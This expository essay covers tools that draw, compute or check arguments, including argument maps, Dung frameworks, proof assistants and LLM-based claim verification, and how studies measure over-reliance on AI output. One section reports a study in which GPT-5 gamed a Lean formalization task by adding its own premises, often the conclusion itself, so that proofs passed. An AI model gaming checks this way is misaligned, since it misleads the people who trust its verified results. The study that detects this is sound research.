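# Building and checking arguments with machines, and the risk of over-relying on them

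## What machines can check in an argument, and what over-reliance means

In logic, an argument is a set of premises offered as reasons for a conclusion. Some programs draw an argument as a diagram. Others work out which of several conflicting arguments to accept, check a mathematical proof line by line or, most recently, write the whole case for a conclusion. Each program does part of the reasoning and leaves the rest to a person, who can easily mistake a check on one part for a check on the whole. People also sometimes accept incorrect output from a machine, which researchers call over-reliance.

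Most arguments are informal. People make them in ordinary language, leave some premises unstated and use words that are open to interpretation. A formal argument is written in a language with exact rules, so a program can check it or compute with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* traces the modern study of informal arguments to the 1970s, when teachers of logic had grown dissatisfied with formal methods for teaching people to judge real arguments. Work in artificial intelligence brought formal methods back into the field from the 1990s, as van Eemeren and Verheij recount in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective* (2017).

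### Valid and sound

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Most logicians hold that validity depends only on form. Any argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid, whatever A, B and C stand for.

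Machines are well suited to checking validity because a program can compare the form of an argument with a list of rules, without any information about the argument's subject. It cannot check this way whether a premise is true, because that depends on the world.

Ordinary sentences do not always show their logical form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that the royal couple are dignitaries on a visit or that they are paying a visit to dignitaries, and different conclusions follow from each reading. Logicians use artificial languages to remove this ambiguity, but someone still has to choose which reading to express.

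### Repairing an argument with an unstated premise

Take the argument "the regulator approved the drug, so it is safe". As it stands it is not valid, since nothing in it connects approval with safety. One more premise, "whatever the regulator approves is safe", closes the gap. Written out formally, with *d* for the drug, the repaired argument is:

```
premise 1:    Approved(d)
premise 2:    for every x, if Approved(x) then Safe(x)
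conclusion:   Safe(d)
```

A program can certify this in two steps. It puts *d* in place of *x* in the second premise, which gives "if Approved(d) then Safe(d)", and then combines that with the first premise. The certificate would be equally valid whatever "Approved" and "Safe" meant.

The dispute is now about the new premise, and it depends on what "safe" means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug after determining that its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks when people use it as the label directs. Meadows (2002), in the FDA's own magazine, quotes the official then in charge of drug evaluation: "Safe does not mean harmless." If "safe" means harmless, the added premise is false, because every drug carries risks. If it means that the benefits outweigh the risks, the premise comes close to describing what approval is, and the remaining question is how often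 the FDA misjudges that balance.

*How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian approvals, counted 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, of which manufacturers or regulators later withdrew 19 (3.6%) for safety reasons. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved by a faster route between 2011 and 2020 were later subject to some safety action. Of the 52, 33 had new warnings added to the label, but only two left the market for safety reasons. A new warning is evidence that a drug is not harmless, but does not necessarily show that it is not worth the risk. A proof-checking program would not have flagged any of this.

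The repair carries a further danger because the formal version has a single predicate, Safe, which people can read in different ways. A regulator may accept premise 2 in the sense that benefits outweigh risks, while a patient reads the conclusion as a promise of no harm. The patient then ends up with a false belief even though every step of the argument checks out.

The repair may also be unfair to whoever made the argument. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier points out that anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion", or even the conclusion itself. The textbook author Stephen Thomas, whom Govier criticises, thinks such repairs are useful because they move all the doubt onto the premises, where people can examine it. Govier replies that the argument may never have been meant to be valid. Someone who argues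 from approval to safety may mean only that approved drugs are usually safe. The 19 Canadian withdrawals would then refute the premise that the analyst added but barely weaken the original argument. A repair can also require many extra premises. Govier finds that a passage of two short inferences from a history of science would need seven or more, and perhaps others after that.

Van Eemeren and Verheij report that most theorists think logic alone is not enough to identify an argument's unstated premise. The analyst should also ask which premise the speaker is committed to, given the context. The analyst has to make this judgement about the speaker before a program can certify anything.

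### When a machine does the translating

Formalisation means translating an informal argument or statement into a formal one. It is faithful if the formal version means what the speaker meant. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand. Language models are AI systems trained on text that write and assess prose, code and proofs, and they can now do much of it.

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a chain of programs that fills in and checks enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Its simplest example goes from "the weather report predicts rain" to "you should take an umbrella". A language model proposes one to three linking premises. A second program turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning, and a third turns the graph into logical formulas. A solver then tests whether the conclusion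 follows. Nearly every test would fail if words had to match exactly, so the system treats sufficiently similar phrases as the same. For example, "tiger walking" counts as "tiger moving" because their similarity score of 0.85 is above a threshold of 0.6. The graphs also drop verb tenses, articles and the difference between singular and plural. This hardly matters in the umbrella example, but in the drug case "was safe" and "is safe" would come out the same.

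It is harder to find out how often a translation goes wrong, because a proof based on a wrong translation can still pass every check. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write the premises, the conclusion and the proof in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. When a model did everything in one pass, the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. The models mostly reported failure when they could not find a proof.

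The problem appeared in a second set-up, in which the model first made its translation and then had to prove the result without changing that translation. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. This is Govier's emptiest repair, but Lean accepts a proof built on it like any other. Comparing the two stages does reveal the added premises. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added any, but it made errors in the translation, which this comparison doesn't help to detect. In one problem it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores and gave the wrong answer. Another language model, which the researchers used to check for bad translations, missed the change.

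### Five kinds of tool

An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims support or oppose which others. A person writes the claims and decides where the arrows between them go. The software arranges and stores them but does not evaluate whether the reasons are good.

In an argumentation framework, a person supplies a set of arguments and specifies which ones attack which others, and the program computes which are acceptable. Suppose one person argues "the regulator approved it, so it is safe" and another replies "the regulator has since withdrawn it". The reply is a defeater, a consideration that, if true, removes or weakens the argument's support for its conclusion. If someone then shows that the withdrawal was a clerical error, the program restores the first argument, but people have to determine whether there was such an error.

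A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and their probabilistic dependencies. People choose the variables and usually estimate the probabilities too, such as how likely liver damage is if the drug is harmful and if it is not. When someone enters evidence, the program updates every other probability in the graph, a calculation people do badly in their heads. If the estimates are poor, the results will be poor too, however precise they look.

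A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of a formal proof. A person or, more recently, a language model has to supply the definitions, the statement to be proved and at least an outline of the proof.

A person using a language model on its own may supply only a question. The model chooses and words the premises, draws the conclusion and, if asked, assesses the result. It is the only one of the five that can do all of this, but its output is not backed by a fixed set of rules, as a proof assistant's is.

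### Measuring the quality of a judgement

To find out whether any of these tools helps, researchers need to score the judgements people reach with it. The cleanest way is to ask questions with known right answers and count the correct responses, but most of the things people argue about have no answer key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly criticises standardised tests of critical thinking for relying on multiple choice, when good arguing in real life is open-ended. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues took 203 problems from FOLIO, a standard collection of logic exercises, and found seven whose premises contradicted each other and one with the wrong answer.

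Essays and other free-form arguments need a marking rubric, which is a list of features with points for each, such as stating the conclusion or answering an objection. Students earn marks only for the features on the list. Those who have spent a term labelling objections in a software package may get better at labelling, and if the rubric gives points for labels, markers will count this as better reasoning. Having two people mark each essay guards against careless marking, but not against bad inferences that the rubric doesn't cover.

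Researchers can score answers without a key or a list by putting the same question to specialists and measuring how closely everyone else agrees with them. But specialists disagree among themselves, and those who trained together may share the same mistakes. A student who notices something the panel missed also loses marks for it.

Studies that compare two groups often report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose students who used a tool average 70 points with a standard deviation of 14, and a control group of the same size without it averages 64 with a standard deviation of 10. Cohen's *d* divides the 6-point difference by a standard deviation pooled from both groups, about 12.2, which gives 0.49. Glass's Δ divides it by the control group's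 standard deviation of 10, which gives 0.60. If scores follow a normal bell curve, a Δ of 0.60 means the average tool user scored higher than about 73% of the control group.

Effect sizes help readers compare studies that used different tests, but they also depend on how much the students' scores vary. A 6-point difference is a full standard deviation in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 6, but less than that in a more varied group. A large effect size also doesn't show that the test was a good measure.

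### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, and its rate is the share of right outputs that people reject. Both describe what people do rather than what they feel. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust on this ground, since a person may distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

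Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 18 of the 20 wrong answers, which is over-reliance of 90%, and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, which is under-reliance of 5%. The user's final score is 78, from accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. The user would have scored 80 by accepting every answer unread.

Under-reliance of only 5% was enough to put the user behind the machine, because the 4 right answers rejected outnumbered the 2 wrong answers caught. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance, the user's score on yes-or-no questions is

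$$a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

and the user beats the machine only if $(1-a)(1-o)$ is greater than $a \times u$. With a machine that is right 99 times in 100, even a user who catches every single error falls behind it by rejecting slightly more than 1% of its right answers. Hence the advice in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) that a test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Many studies have not done so. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found 13 that reported over-reliance and only 8 that reported under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the figures may not carry over to professionals.

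Acceptance is not quite the same thing as influence, either. Suppose the user had answered all 100 questions before seeing the machine's answers and got 58 right. On the 20 questions where the machine was wrong, the user had already made the same mistake 16 times and had been right 4 times; seeing the machine's answer, the user gave up 2 of those 4. On the other 80, the user had been wrong 26 times and switched to the right answer in 22 of them. The machine lifted this user from 58 to 78, and talked the user out of a right answer just twice. Published definitions turn this one record into very different rates:

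| What counts as over-reliance | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of all wrong outputs | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Right first answers given up, out of those that met a wrong output | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all first answers that differed from the machine's | 2 of 30 | 7% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all right first answers | 2 of 58 | 3% |

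The first row doesn't require anyone to record a first answer, but it includes mistakes people would have made without the machine's influence. The second row follows from the outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes, and the third is a formula from the appendix to Raees and Papangelis. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses the last row and reports over-reliance of only 1.7% among teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems, but the rate rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

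All four rates assume that each output is either right or wrong. A ten-page case for approving a drug may contain forty claims, two of them false, and a reader may accept the conclusion while doubting half the reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures do not work for text of this kind, and they suggest, among other remedies, controlled studies with planted errors. An experimenter who puts a false dosage figure into the ten pages knows of at least one error in them and can count the readers who miss it.

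## Students drawing argument maps in a Princeton seminar

Between 2013 and 2017, seven groups of first-year students at Princeton University each spent a semester turning philosophy papers into argument maps. The students and their teachers did all the reasoning, while the software drew the boxes and lines and kept the layout tidy when students moved things around.

### How to draw a map

Take this short passage: "Australia should open safe injecting rooms for heroin users. The rooms will cut deaths among users here, because they have cut them in other countries." The mapper first finds the conclusion and puts it at the top, then places the reasons underneath and adds whatever premises the author left out. Suppose an opponent also objects that the rooms will attract drug dealers. Written out as text, the map looks like this, with square brackets around the claims that the mapper supplied:

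```
Australia should open safe injecting rooms for heroin users.
  BECAUSE
    1. The rooms will cut deaths among heroin users in Australia.
         BECAUSE
           1a. The rooms have cut such deaths in other countries.
           1b. [Australia resembles those countries in the ways that matter.]
    2. [Australia should do whatever cuts deaths among heroin users,
        provided it has no other serious social cost.]
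    3. [The rooms will have no other serious social cost.]
         HOWEVER
           3a. The rooms will draw drug dealers to the streets nearby.
           3b. [Dealers on those streets are a serious social cost.]
```

The example is adapted from Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, which describes teaching the method at the University of Melbourne. Claims 1, 2 and 3 share a single "because" since they make up one reason. If any of them is false, the other two no longer support the conclusion. If the author had added that the rooms keep used needles out of parks, that would be a separate reason with its own "because", and it could support the conclusion even if the rooms saved no lives. People don't have to distinguish these two structures in ordinary conversation. According to Twardy, students confuse them more than anything else, and even very bright students do so surprisingly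 often.

Two rules, which Twardy credits to Neil Thomason, help find unstated premises. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every important term in the conclusion must appear in each reason, so a conclusion about rabbits cannot rest on premises that don't include rabbits. Here the conclusion contains "should" but the author's stated reason does not, so the map needs premise 2. Under the "Holding Hands" rule, an important term in one premise must appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. Premise 2 introduces "serious social cost", and premise 3 meets the rule by repeating it. The Rabbit Rule also requires claim 1b, which supplies the term "Australia" missing from 1a.

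Anyone who can match words can apply these rules, but Twardy's students kept forgetting to use them for half the semester. The rules show where a premise is missing but not how strong it should be. Premise 2, for example, could say that Australia should *usually* do what cuts deaths. It is hard to decide which version the author would accept, a problem Govier raised about all such repairs.

The objection is attached to claim 3, the claim it counters, and does not apply to the claim about deaths. Some programs let users thicken a line to mark a stronger reason, but professional evidence analysts disagree about whether to put numbers on arguments. Engineers draw similar diagrams to argue that an aircraft is safe.

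### Twelve weeks of mapping

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the Princeton seminar, which taught 105 students in classes of fifteen. In a typical three-hour session, students worked in groups of two or three on excerpts from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors walked around helping. The instructors rarely explained the readings. For the first four weeks, students filled in blanks in partly finished maps for homework, and after that they built maps from scratch. They got advice on their drafts, revised them, and then received individual written comments on the finished work, often with a model solution. The course aimed for students to spend ten or more hours a week analyzing arguments.

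The researchers measured the effect with the logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which present short arguments unlike the texts in the seminar. They tested the seminar students and 56 other Princeton first-years at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. Half the students took form A first and half took form B first, so a difference in difficulty between the forms could not explain the gain.

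Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time. The control group gained about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. The difference gives an effect size of *d* = 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

The researchers got 0.71 by dividing the lead by the standard deviation of the students' *gains*, which varied less than their scores did. Measured against the spread of scores on the first test, the lead of 2.1 questions is only about half a standard deviation. The seminar students had also started lower, at 15.9 against 17.4, and students who started lower tended to gain more whichever group they were in. When the researchers adjusted for this, the lead fell to 1.5 questions, with an interval from 0.67 to 2.34. This is still a real improvement on a test where scores are hard to raise, but 0.71 makes it look larger than it is.

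The essays point the same way. In one semester the seminar shared a set of readings and essay topics with a large introductory philosophy course. A grader who knew neither the authors nor the hypothesis marked all 15 seminar essays and a random 44 from the lecture course, on nine-point scales:

| Average mark | Seminar | Lecture course |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the essay | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy in presenting the arguments | 6.9 | 5.5 |
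| Understanding of the arguments | 7.5 | 5.8 |

The combined effect size was 0.87, but with only 15 seminar essays the interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48. The scale measured how well the student understood the arguments and gave no points for labelling their parts, so it avoids the worst problem with marking rubrics. But the scores depend on one person's judgement, and nobody had compared the two groups' essays before the course began.

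### What the seminar's gain can be credited to

Princeton's enrolment rules prevented random assignment. Students applied for the seminar, and the researchers recruited the control group mainly from those who had shown interest but found no place, which made it a better comparison than most. The two groups had similar test scores on entering university and planned to major in similar subjects. They may still have differed in motivation by the second test. The seminar students had just spent a semester on argument analysis with teachers they liked, in a course they rated 4.9 out of 5, while the controls had volunteered or come for $20.

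A bigger difficulty is that the control students had no training in argument analysis. The study compared the ordinary Princeton curriculum with ten hours a week of close reading, discussion, revision and personal feedback using maps. A seminar that did all of this in prose might have worked just as well. Cullen and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the rest of the course, and they describe laboratory experiments, then under way, in which one group learns from diagrams and another from matching verbal descriptions.

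Mapping courses had reported large gains well before this. The best known was at Melbourne, where Tim van Gelder designed the teaching method, software and course materials and also taught the course. Philosophers at Monash University doubted the results and agreed to compare their own course with Melbourne's. Melbourne's students improved far more. Twardy, one of the sceptics, then took over the Melbourne lectures to find out whether the gains depended on van Gelder's enthusiasm. His class of about 135 gained 0.72 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, against about 0.8 under van Gelder. So the method still worked with a different teacher, though Twardy acknowledges that there was no proper control group.

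In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) pooled 26 such before-and-after studies and found an average gain of about 0.7. The 15 with the most intensive mapping averaged 0.85. For comparison, he cites estimates of 0.11 for a semester at university without such a course and 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general. Comparing these averages is a weak substitute for a control group because the students, teachers and tests differ between the studies.

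The measured gain depends heavily on the test. Cullen and colleagues report that when students in some later mapping studies took both the California test and the LSAT questions, the effect on the LSAT was only a third as large. They consider the California test a poor instrument whose two forms share some questions and are not equally hard. If the same ratio held for van Gelder's pooled studies, their effect of 0.7 would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.3. The Princeton students' before-and-after gain was 0.77 on the LSAT, so their result is more impressive than the similar Melbourne numbers. The seminar's ratio of three instructors to fifteen students would make it too expensive for most universities to copy.

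### Experiments with stricter controls

Few studies in this field assign students at random, and those that do have less encouraging results. *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, by van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, examined the experiments on four early programs, including van Gelder's, and found one that was clearly sound in design. That experiment randomly assigned 60 students to record the evidence on a scientific puzzle in a graph, a table or plain text, using the program Belvedere. The groups did not differ significantly on a multiple-choice test or in the essays they wrote afterwards, though the trend favoured the table over the graph, and the graph over the text.

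A law school experiment with another program, Questmap, compared 33 students who had mapped arguments in groups all semester with 40 who had worked alone by conventional methods. The mappers averaged 5.15 on the final exam and the others averaged 4.50, but the difference could be due to chance. The students had also chosen their own groups. Only Convince Me, a program that compares users' beliefs with the arguments they have entered, produced a significant advantage over paper and pencil. That study had 20 participants and didn't report how it assigned them.

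Van den Braak and colleagues thought it premature to claim that the tools cause better arguments but reasonable to assume some benefit, because most results leaned that way. That seems fair, since the Belvedere students used the program only briefly. An experiment with 20 people per group will also miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not, so a null result like this is weak evidence about a twelve-week course.

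A 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer pooled 12 experiments in which 1,235 school and university students argued with each other through software. According to TUM Clearinghouse's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students' argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?*, a summary for teachers, the software improved argumentation by 0.39 standard deviations and knowledge of the subject by 0.00. The first figure is weak evidence for mapping because only two of the experiments tested argument maps, and their effect was 0.17, too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The large effect, 0.91, came from scripts that specified who should speak when and what to contribute.

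The zero effect on subject knowledge also fits poorly with the Princeton essays, in which the seminar students showed a better understanding of their readings than the control students did. One possible reason is that arguments make up much of the subject matter in philosophy. A biology student can learn to lay out a case about genetic engineering without learning more genetics.

Studies published since then have settled little. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews research on mapping in higher education. Its literature search, from February 2024, found 45 studies, 26 of which had fewer than 50 participants. It classed 34 as quasi-experiments, which compare conditions without random assignment, and none as a randomised trial. Outcomes ranged from standard tests to course grades to the maps themselves, so the results are hard to pool. The review describes robust evidence as scarce.

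### When a language model helps with the map

Van Gelder thinks the main obstacle to wider use of argument mapping is feedback, because few people are good enough at mapping to give it. A language model could give comments at any hour, or draw the map itself. The classroom evidence so far is thin. In *Argument-Mapping Using ChatGPT to Enhance the Quality of Scientific Arguments for Students* (Nakrowi, Nugraha and Yanti, 2025), 26 Indonesian students filled in a map of their argument while ChatGPT found information, gave feedback and played the opponent. Three months after the first test, average writing scores had risen from 50% to 63% among the nursing students and from 56% to 70% among the trainee teachers. There was no control group, so the rise could have come from the map, the chatbot or three more months of university.

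Crudele and Raffaghelli (2026), in *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking*, compared three conditions with 17 students in Padua. Five students mapped printed texts, five mapped texts that combined several media, and seven used ChatGPT without maps. Both mapping groups also gave ChatGPT the same tasks and compared its answers with their own. On a final written opinion marked out of 6, the print group averaged 3.4, the mixed-media group 4.4 and the ChatGPT-only group 3.9, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some students noticed that ChatGPT's arguments and objections were off-topic, but they used it soon after its release, so their complaints are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

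Current models still make some of the same mistakes as students. Cullen and colleagues list unnecessary premises among common student errors. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reports that 32.2% of an automated system's reconstructions contained premises that played no part in proving the conclusion. The researchers use a solver to find and remove the premises that no valid proof uses.

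People can also build a mistake into the instructions they give a model. *Graphionale* (2026) prompts a model to turn text into a map by drawing a separate arrow from each premise to the conclusion, and to use arrows only for support. A map of the injecting-rooms passage made this way would show claims 1, 2 and 3 as if each could support the conclusion on its own, which is the confusion Twardy's students had to unlearn. It would also have no arrow for the objection about dealers.

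*Glassbox* (2026) has models map the reasoning behind their own answers. Adding maps mostly changed accuracy little. On one test of 1,000 questions, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.0% without a map and between 86.5% and 91.4% with one, depending on the style of map. The largest drops, on another test, were about 5 points. The maps show the reasons the model states, which may not be the process that produced the answer. The researchers still plan to study whether the maps help people notice errors planted in the reasoning, so there is no rate of over-reliance to report.

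### From test scores to decisions

The Princeton students took their second test at the end of the course, so the result doesn't show how long the gain lasted. It also doesn't show that they went on to make better decisions. LSAT scores do predict academic performance, and many of the students said they had used mapping in other courses, but a decision about injecting rooms depends on things that no logical reasoning test covers. Someone has to find out whether deaths really fell in the other countries, and then decide how much trouble with dealers a saved life is worth. They can get both answers wrong even if their map includes both questions.

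Van den Braak and colleagues cared about this because they were designing software for criminal investigations. They knew of no experiment that had tested argument maps on police investigators, and were wary of assuming that classroom results would apply to them.

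## Software that computes which arguments stand

An argument map can show an objection to a conclusion and a reply to that objection, but readers have to work out for themselves whether the conclusion still stands. With an argumentation framework, a program works this out by applying a fixed rule to the arguments and attacks that people have entered.

### Dung's framework

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard version in 1995. It has only two parts, a set of arguments and a list of attacks from one argument to another. The dispute about a withdrawn drug makes a small example:

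```
A: The regulator approved the drug, so it is safe.
B: The regulator has since withdrawn the drug.
C: The withdrawal notice was a clerical error.
```

C attacks B.
B attacks A.
```

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if its members, between them, attack every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Here {A, C} is admissible, since only B attacks A, and C attacks B. But {A} is not admissible, because A does not attack B.

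The most cautious rule accepts what Dung called the grounded extension. The program starts with nothing accepted and keeps adding whatever the accepted arguments defend, until nothing changes. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, write this as

$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = \Gamma(E_k)$$

where Γ(*S*) is the set of arguments that *S* defends. In the first round only C gets in, because nothing attacks it. In the second, C defends A against B, so A joins. The third round adds nothing, and the program stops with A and C accepted.

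A more permissive rule uses preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that would stop being admissible if any arguments were added. In this example, {A, C} is the only one, so both rules give the same answer.

If the regulator insists that the notice was genuine, B also attacks C. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded procedure stops immediately with nothing accepted. But {A, C} is still admissible, because C attacks B, and {B} is now admissible too, because B attacks C. Neither set can be enlarged and remain admissible, so there are two preferred extensions, one in which the case for safety is accepted and one in which it is rejected. Someone deciding whether to take the drug would probably want the more cautious grounded procedure, while a lawyer looking for a position that can survive attack would be more interested in the preferred extensions.

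None of this depends on what the arguments say, so a silly objection that nobody has answered defeats a good argument. Later systems add some of what Dung left out. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) explains that structured systems such as ASPIC+ connect each argument to its premises and rules of inference, so a program can find attacks by looking for contradictions between them. Other systems let arguments support as well as attack each other, and give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 or a level of trust in its source. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) notes that the framework fixes only the range of the starting strengths, so an assessor has to assign the values.

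### Whether people reach the same verdicts

If the rules match human reasoning, people who read a dispute in plain English should mostly reach the verdict that the program computes. An early experiment by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues found that people accept a claim again once someone has answered the attack on it, as with A in the first example. *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, reported a harder test in 2014 with 161 online participants.

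Each participant read one of eight short texts, a basic and an extended version for each of four topics. In the basic version, two speakers contradict each other, and the reader has a reason to prefer the second. For example, a politician says that a region's citizens will be poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they won't. The theory accepts the expert's argument. The extended version adds something that cancels this advantage, such as newer research that contradicts the document. The speakers are then like B and C when each attacks the other, so the cautious rule accepts neither. Participants could side with either speaker or say that they couldn't tell.

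| Topic | Basic version: sided with the second speaker, as predicted | Extended version: couldn't tell, as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

In total, 48 of the 77 people who read a basic version gave the predicted answer (62%), as did 40 of the 84 who read an extended one (48%). Random guessing would give 33%. In the extended versions, the predicted answer was the most common one but not a majority, although Cerutti and colleagues describe both results as majorities.

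They trace the departures to what people already knew about the topic. The basic weather and car texts have the same logical form, yet 45% of the weather readers (nine people) couldn't tell who was right, compared with 32% of the car readers (seven people). With so few people, the gap alone means little, but the readers' explanations are better evidence. The undecided car readers mostly said they lacked information, while most of the undecided weather readers gave reasons specific to the topic, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate."

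Responses to the extended romance text differed most from the theory's predictions. Nearly half its readers (48%) sided with the first speaker, and few were undecided. The researchers suspect that people treat such a personal, high-stakes subject differently. But this text also cancelled the second speaker's advantage in a logically different way from the other three texts, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

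People can also agree with the theory by accident. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy. The median was 6.5 for the basic car text and 2 for the basic romance text. Yet 69% of the romance text's readers sided with the second speaker. Many of them must have reached the theory's verdict without accepting its premise that the second speaker was more trustworthy.

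A person could fix the weather case by adding "forecasts are unreliable" as another argument. The program would then take it into account, but only because someone had thought of it.

### Assistants for people who argue

Verheij (2003), in *Artificial argument assistants for defeasible argumentation*, argues that software should help people produce arguments, not reason in their place. His field is law, where rules have exceptions, leave gaps and sometimes conflict. A judge therefore has to build a theory of the case by looking for reasons for and against it, rather than simply match facts to rules. An automated reasoner would need all the relevant law and facts in its knowledge base, but an assistant can leave most of these difficulties to the user. The assistant keeps track of the reasons on each side and recalculates in the background which statements are currently justified, much as a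 word processor checks spelling.

Verheij's example is a pub fight that leaves someone with several broken ribs and complications. In one precedent, broken ribs without complications did not count as grievous bodily harm, but in another, broken ribs with complications did. A finding of grievous bodily harm raises the maximum sentence from two years to eight. A lawyer has to notice that the complications make the difference and enter this as a reason. The accused also denies being there, while ten witnesses say otherwise, and the software can't determine who is telling the truth.

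Ten people, mostly law students and staff in Maastricht, tried an early version of Verheij's program. They followed the reasons and objections fairly well but had trouble with warrants, the statements that explain why a reason supports a conclusion. Verheij redesigned the interface after this usability test, which did not measure whether people argued better with the program.

Salvit, Li and colleagues came closer to testing decisions in *Employing Argumentation to Support Human Decision Making*. Their program, ArgTrust, lets users set how much they trust each source, from 0 to 1. It then works out the attacks between arguments and applies the grounded rule. In their illustration, a commander is considering a raid. Paid informants say there are too many enemy fighters for the raid to be safe, but the commander has little trust in them, so their report does not defeat the case for going ahead.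 A report from a reconnaissance team that the commander trusts does defeat it.

Twenty-two students and engineers read about an earthquake in an invented country and decided which of two rebel militias was encouraging more violence. They then explored the same information in ArgTrust and reconsidered their decision. Five changed it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that ArgTrust's diagrams helped people notice things they had missed.

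That may be so, but the study had no control group that just read the text again, so the five may have changed their minds because they had a second look. The researchers also did not score either decision as right or wrong, so the changes may have been for the worse. The sample is so small that the true share of people who would switch could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

Seven participants found the task less demanding with the software and eight found it more demanding. Nine said they understood the scenario better. Salvit and colleagues report that seven understood it less well, although their figures for the separate groups add up to four. The six psychology students found the task much harder with the software, and their average understanding fell. The researchers sensibly conclude that non-technical users may need more training. A study of this size can reveal such problems but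 can't show whether the tool improves decisions. One participant wrote that it helped "to tell me what I'm supposed to think", but over-reliance can't be calculated without a right answer to compare with participants' decisions.

### When a language model writes the arguments

Verheij wanted people to supply the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model supply them and a formula decide. (In other research, two AI systems argue and a human judge decides.) Their system checks whether a claim is true in four steps:

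1. It asks the model for one short argument for the claim and one against. A deeper version then asks for an argument for and against each of those.
2. It asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100%, that each argument is valid and makes a good case for or against its target. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. A formula combines these scores, starting with the arguments furthest from the claim.
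4. If the claim's final score is above 0.5, the system labels it true.

Let *b* be the claim's starting score, *s* the strength of its support and *t* the strength of the attack on it. The final score is

$$b + (1-b)(s-t) \ \text{ if } s \ge t, \qquad b - b(t-s) \ \text{ if } s < t$$

With several supporters of strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, *s* is $1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots$, and the strengths of attackers combine the same way. The results look like probabilities, but unlike the numbers in a Bayesian network, they don't obey the laws of probability.

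One claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attack at 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim would end at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The system reported 0.75, which requires a starting score of about 0.7, so most of the final score came from the starting score rather than the arguments.

The accuracy figures suggest that this is typical. The researchers used sets of 500 claims, half of them true. These are the results for two OpenAI models from 2024, with one argument on each side:

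| Claims | Model | Plain question | Model's confidence alone | Arguments, starting from that confidence | Arguments, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| General reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
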